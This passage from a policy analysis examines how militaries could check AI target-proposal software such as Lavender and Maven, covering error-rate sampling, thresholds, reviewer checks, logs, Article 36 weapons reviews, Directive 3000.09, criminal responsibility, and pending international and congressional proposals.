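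| Target record | Expiry date, independent recheck | Analysts' time, lapsed targets | Agencies have rechecked old records but published no error counts |
| Reviewer's habits | Evidence the software did not use | Minutes per target, rejected fighters | Experiments on advice, none on real target files |

### Definitions and thresholds

A written definition should specify whom the category includes and excludes, the legal basis for doing so, the evidence analysts need and the date the definition took effect. Lawyers and engineers have to use the same text. If it excludes civil defence workers, an auditor can show that an engineer who labels them as fighters is breaking a rule.

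Fixed definitions of target categories slow a force's response when the enemy changes. If the police start to fight alongside an armed group, the force has to issue a new definition before its software can propose police units as targets, and engineers may need days to relabel the data and retrain the model. In the meantime, soldiers could still attack individual police officers who were taking a direct part in hostilities.

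To set thresholds, the force first needs to measure how often flags are wrong. Suppose analysts thoroughly investigate a random sample of 200 flags and find that 28, or 14%, are wrong. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 9% and 19%. At ten hours per investigation, this would take 50 analysts a week, and they would have to repeat it after the system is retrained or after a mass evacuation.

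Someone also has to check how a new threshold would change the list before adopting it. In the invented territory with 30,000 fighters, an officer who switches to the low threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 18,160 civilians to the list. If only a named senior commander could make that change, in writing and with both numbers stated, a shift officer could not make it just because targets had run short. Keeping the higher threshold leaves the 1,500 fighters off the list, and some of them may go on to kill people.

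### Precautions at each stage

Wolf identifies possible precautions at every stage from legal qualification to location, though most have a military drawback. Legal qualification needs the same care as it would without AI. When choosing a method, a force could have analysts classify targets without the software if they make fewer mistakes that way, but it would then find fewer targets. When choosing features, it could use a more complex combination of proxies, which may reduce false positives but takes more computing and delays the system's use.

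The value of a human check depends on how often the software's proposals are wrong. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each proposal looking for evidence the software did not use, and catches half of the wrong ones. Keeping one civilian off the list then takes five hours of checking if 20% of proposals are wrong, and 100 hours if 1% are.

The evidence also has to be more informative than the reported check that Lavender's targets were male. With facial recognition software, a force can require a closer match with the stored image. It will then attack fewer people through mistaken identity but miss more of the people it is looking for.

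To find out what share of errors reviewers catch, a force could plant files on fictitious civilians among the real target proposals. Airport screeners take a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The planted files would take up reviewers' time, and the force would need a reliable way to remove any that reviewers approved. No military is publicly known to do this.

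### Records and logs

An expiry date would have suspended the Minab record until someone confirmed it from a source not derived from the old entry. A remark like the one an analyst made in 2019 should also suspend a record, whichever tool it is in, even though this would sometimes suspend a real target by mistake.

Investigators need logs to work out what went wrong, though logs do not prevent drift. Without them, US Central Command could not say whether AI had supported the strike in al-Qaim. A useful log would record the score, the threshold, the model version, the age of the data and any prompt, as well as what the reviewer opened and decided. Software can save most of this automatically, so logging slows targeting very little. Armed forces also dislike logs because an enemy might capture them, and because a log showing that an officer approved a target in 20 seconds could be used as evidence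 in court.

### Does advisory software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews, usually in secret, and no international body checks them. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

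Lawyers disagree about whether the Article 36 duty of review covers decision-support software. Those who say it does not argue that the software only provides information, as maps and binoculars do, and that a person still decides. They also argue that the duty would have no obvious limit if every database that helped to plan an attack needed a review. Those who say it does argue that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, and that a system that determines whom a force considers attacking changes how the force fights. Wolf refers in passing to classification by proxy features as "a method of warfare", and if that is right, Article 36 applies to it.

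The second view seems stronger for software that proposes people or buildings as targets, because a flaw in that software can lead to thousands of wrong proposals. It is much weaker for a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

Even where states accept the duty, a single review before adoption is not enough. In the invented territory, lawyers who reviewed the system at the high threshold would approve a list in which 14% of the flags were wrong. A few weeks later, officers could lower the threshold and raise that share to 44% without adopting a new system. The approval would have to specify a threshold and a model version, and lapse when either changed.

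### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023), probably does not cover software that only proposes targets. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Weapon systems include a missile battery that picks out targets for its operator, but not a program that compiles a target list weeks before an attack. Maven is harder to classify because it both proposes targets and sends firing orders to artillery units.

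A congressional proposal supports this reading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover AI for operational planning, target development, choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not cover such software now.

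In May 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting and missile interceptors, not target lists. No new version appears to have been published by early December. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the directive into law. This would prevent the Pentagon from dropping the directive's requirements at will, but would not extend them to target lists.

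### Who is responsible for a wrong classification?

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. It is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if nobody intended them, and it may owe compensation. However, a reasonable mistake made after proper checks is not a violation. Victims of an unreasonable mistake still need a court with jurisdiction or a government willing to pay.

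Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order, but the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they can use AI (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Criminal responsibility also depends on what a commander knew or intended. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and most lawyers read that as excluding recklessness.

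A commander who honestly but negligently believed that a school was a barracks has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, even if the state has breached its duty to verify the target. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab might meet the tribunal's standard but probably not the Rome Statute's. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court.

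Under command responsibility, military superiors can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes they should have known about, but only if their subordinates committed a crime. An analyst's honest mistake may not be a crime, and if it isn't, the doctrine doesn't make the superior liable either.

No court appears to have decided what intent means for an officer who approves 1,000 proposals from a system that is wrong one time in ten. Under the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that the officer was practically certain that some civilians would be attacked. The defence would reply that a court must judge each attack separately.

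If the prosecutor's argument succeeded, a force that measured its error rate would be creating evidence against its own commanders. Some forces might therefore prefer not to measure it. A legal duty to measure the error rate would remove that option, which is a good reason to impose the duty.

Analysts rarely know enough about an attack to be guilty of a war crime, but the military can discipline them for ordinary carelessness. American military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty. A supplier's staff could be complicit if they knowingly helped to commit a crime, but this is hard to prove for software with many lawful uses. American courts also protect contractors from many lawsuits over products that the government specified and approved. Palantir's position that it is not responsible for the data in Maven would probably be another obstacle to holding it liable.

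A wrong strike can have several causes at once, including bad data, a faulty output and a hurried reviewer. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns that this makes responsibility harder to establish, although the law still places it on humans. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Investigators would then know whom to question, but would still need the logs to find out what that person knew.

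### International proposals

The most advanced international talks are about autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, its review conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

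The talks concern only weapons that can attack without human approval, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Lavender and Maven would therefore fall outside the instrument as long as a person approves each attack, even after only a brief review.

The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It pointed to a resolution that the General Assembly's First Committee approved in October 2026, in which 163 states called for negotiations. These demands do not cover decision-support systems either, though Wolf lists an April 2025 ICRC submission among the works that stress verification when forces use such systems.

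Two broader texts apply to AI decision-support systems. General Assembly Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative whose current text dates from November 2023, calls for testing, auditable methods and training against automation bias. It also recommends legal reviews for military AI in general, which avoids the dispute over Article 36. Neither text is binding, and neither sets a standard for how accurate a target list must be.

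Blanchard and Bruun of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, write that states could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They consider any of the three justifiable and recommend that states examine whether a separate process is needed. They also want new efforts to build on what diplomats have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons, and they call for more research into the problems specific to decision support.

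Adding these systems to the Geneva talks would save time at first, but the consensus rule would let any state that opposes limits on target-generating software block the whole instrument. A separate process would avoid this, though it would probably take years to produce anything.

### Proposals in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed rules that do cover targeting software. In the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, Section 1647 applies to autonomous weapons and to military AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, it would:

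- sort systems into two tiers according to the human judgment needed to limit the risk to life
- require tests in realistic conditions and an updated legal review
- create a repository of incidents in which systems failed.

The Senate bill would also have the Pentagon train staff to question and override the software's outputs. The House version would require incident reporting, rules on auditability and the extension of Directive 3000.09. Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the elections.

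Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the ban only if a system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people doing similar work. The Senate's defence bill adopts the ban without the waiver. This makes the ban stricter but apparently drops the error standard, which was the clearest standard for accuracy, although nobody had proposed applying it to target lists.

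Several bills would require records. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI, and Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. According to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI. None systematically requires the military to assess how a system would affect civilians before deploying it, and none addresses the pace of attacks. Gillibrand's bill also leaves out semi-autonomous systems, according to Responsible Statecraft, which quotes concerns that exceptions could make such legislation ineffective.

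On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses, including researchers and campaigners from Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Carnegie Endowment, warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a problem for the bills, most of which treat human judgment as the main safeguard without saying how much time or information a reviewer needs. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

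### Do slower checks cost lives?

Officers have good reason to worry about delay. A missile launcher may fire at a city while an analyst spends half an hour looking for a second source. Even Senator Slotkin, who wants limits, calls for the military to adopt AI "at speed and at scale" in her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, quoted by NDTV, states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

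The objection is most serious for a war between major powers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would be much use against China, because of the pace and scale of the fighting. The Pentagon maintains that the methods in its plan for reducing civilian harm can be scaled up to such a war, but neither claim has been tested in one.

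One reply is the "insurgent math" of Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan. He holds that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies, according to ProPublica's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and it fits a guerrilla war better than a naval war with China.

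Another reply, which also applies to a war with China, is that striking the wrong targets wastes weapons. If 14% of the targets on a list are wrong, a force that fires 1,000 long-range missiles at them wastes 140 that it may not be able to replace before the war ends.

Most of the safeguards take little time at the moment of attack. Before a war, lawyers can write definitions and analysts can recheck fixed sites, and software can keep logs during it. Delay matters most for targets that may soon move or fire, so a force could shorten its checks for those and still require a recent image before attacking a building that has been in its files for ten years.
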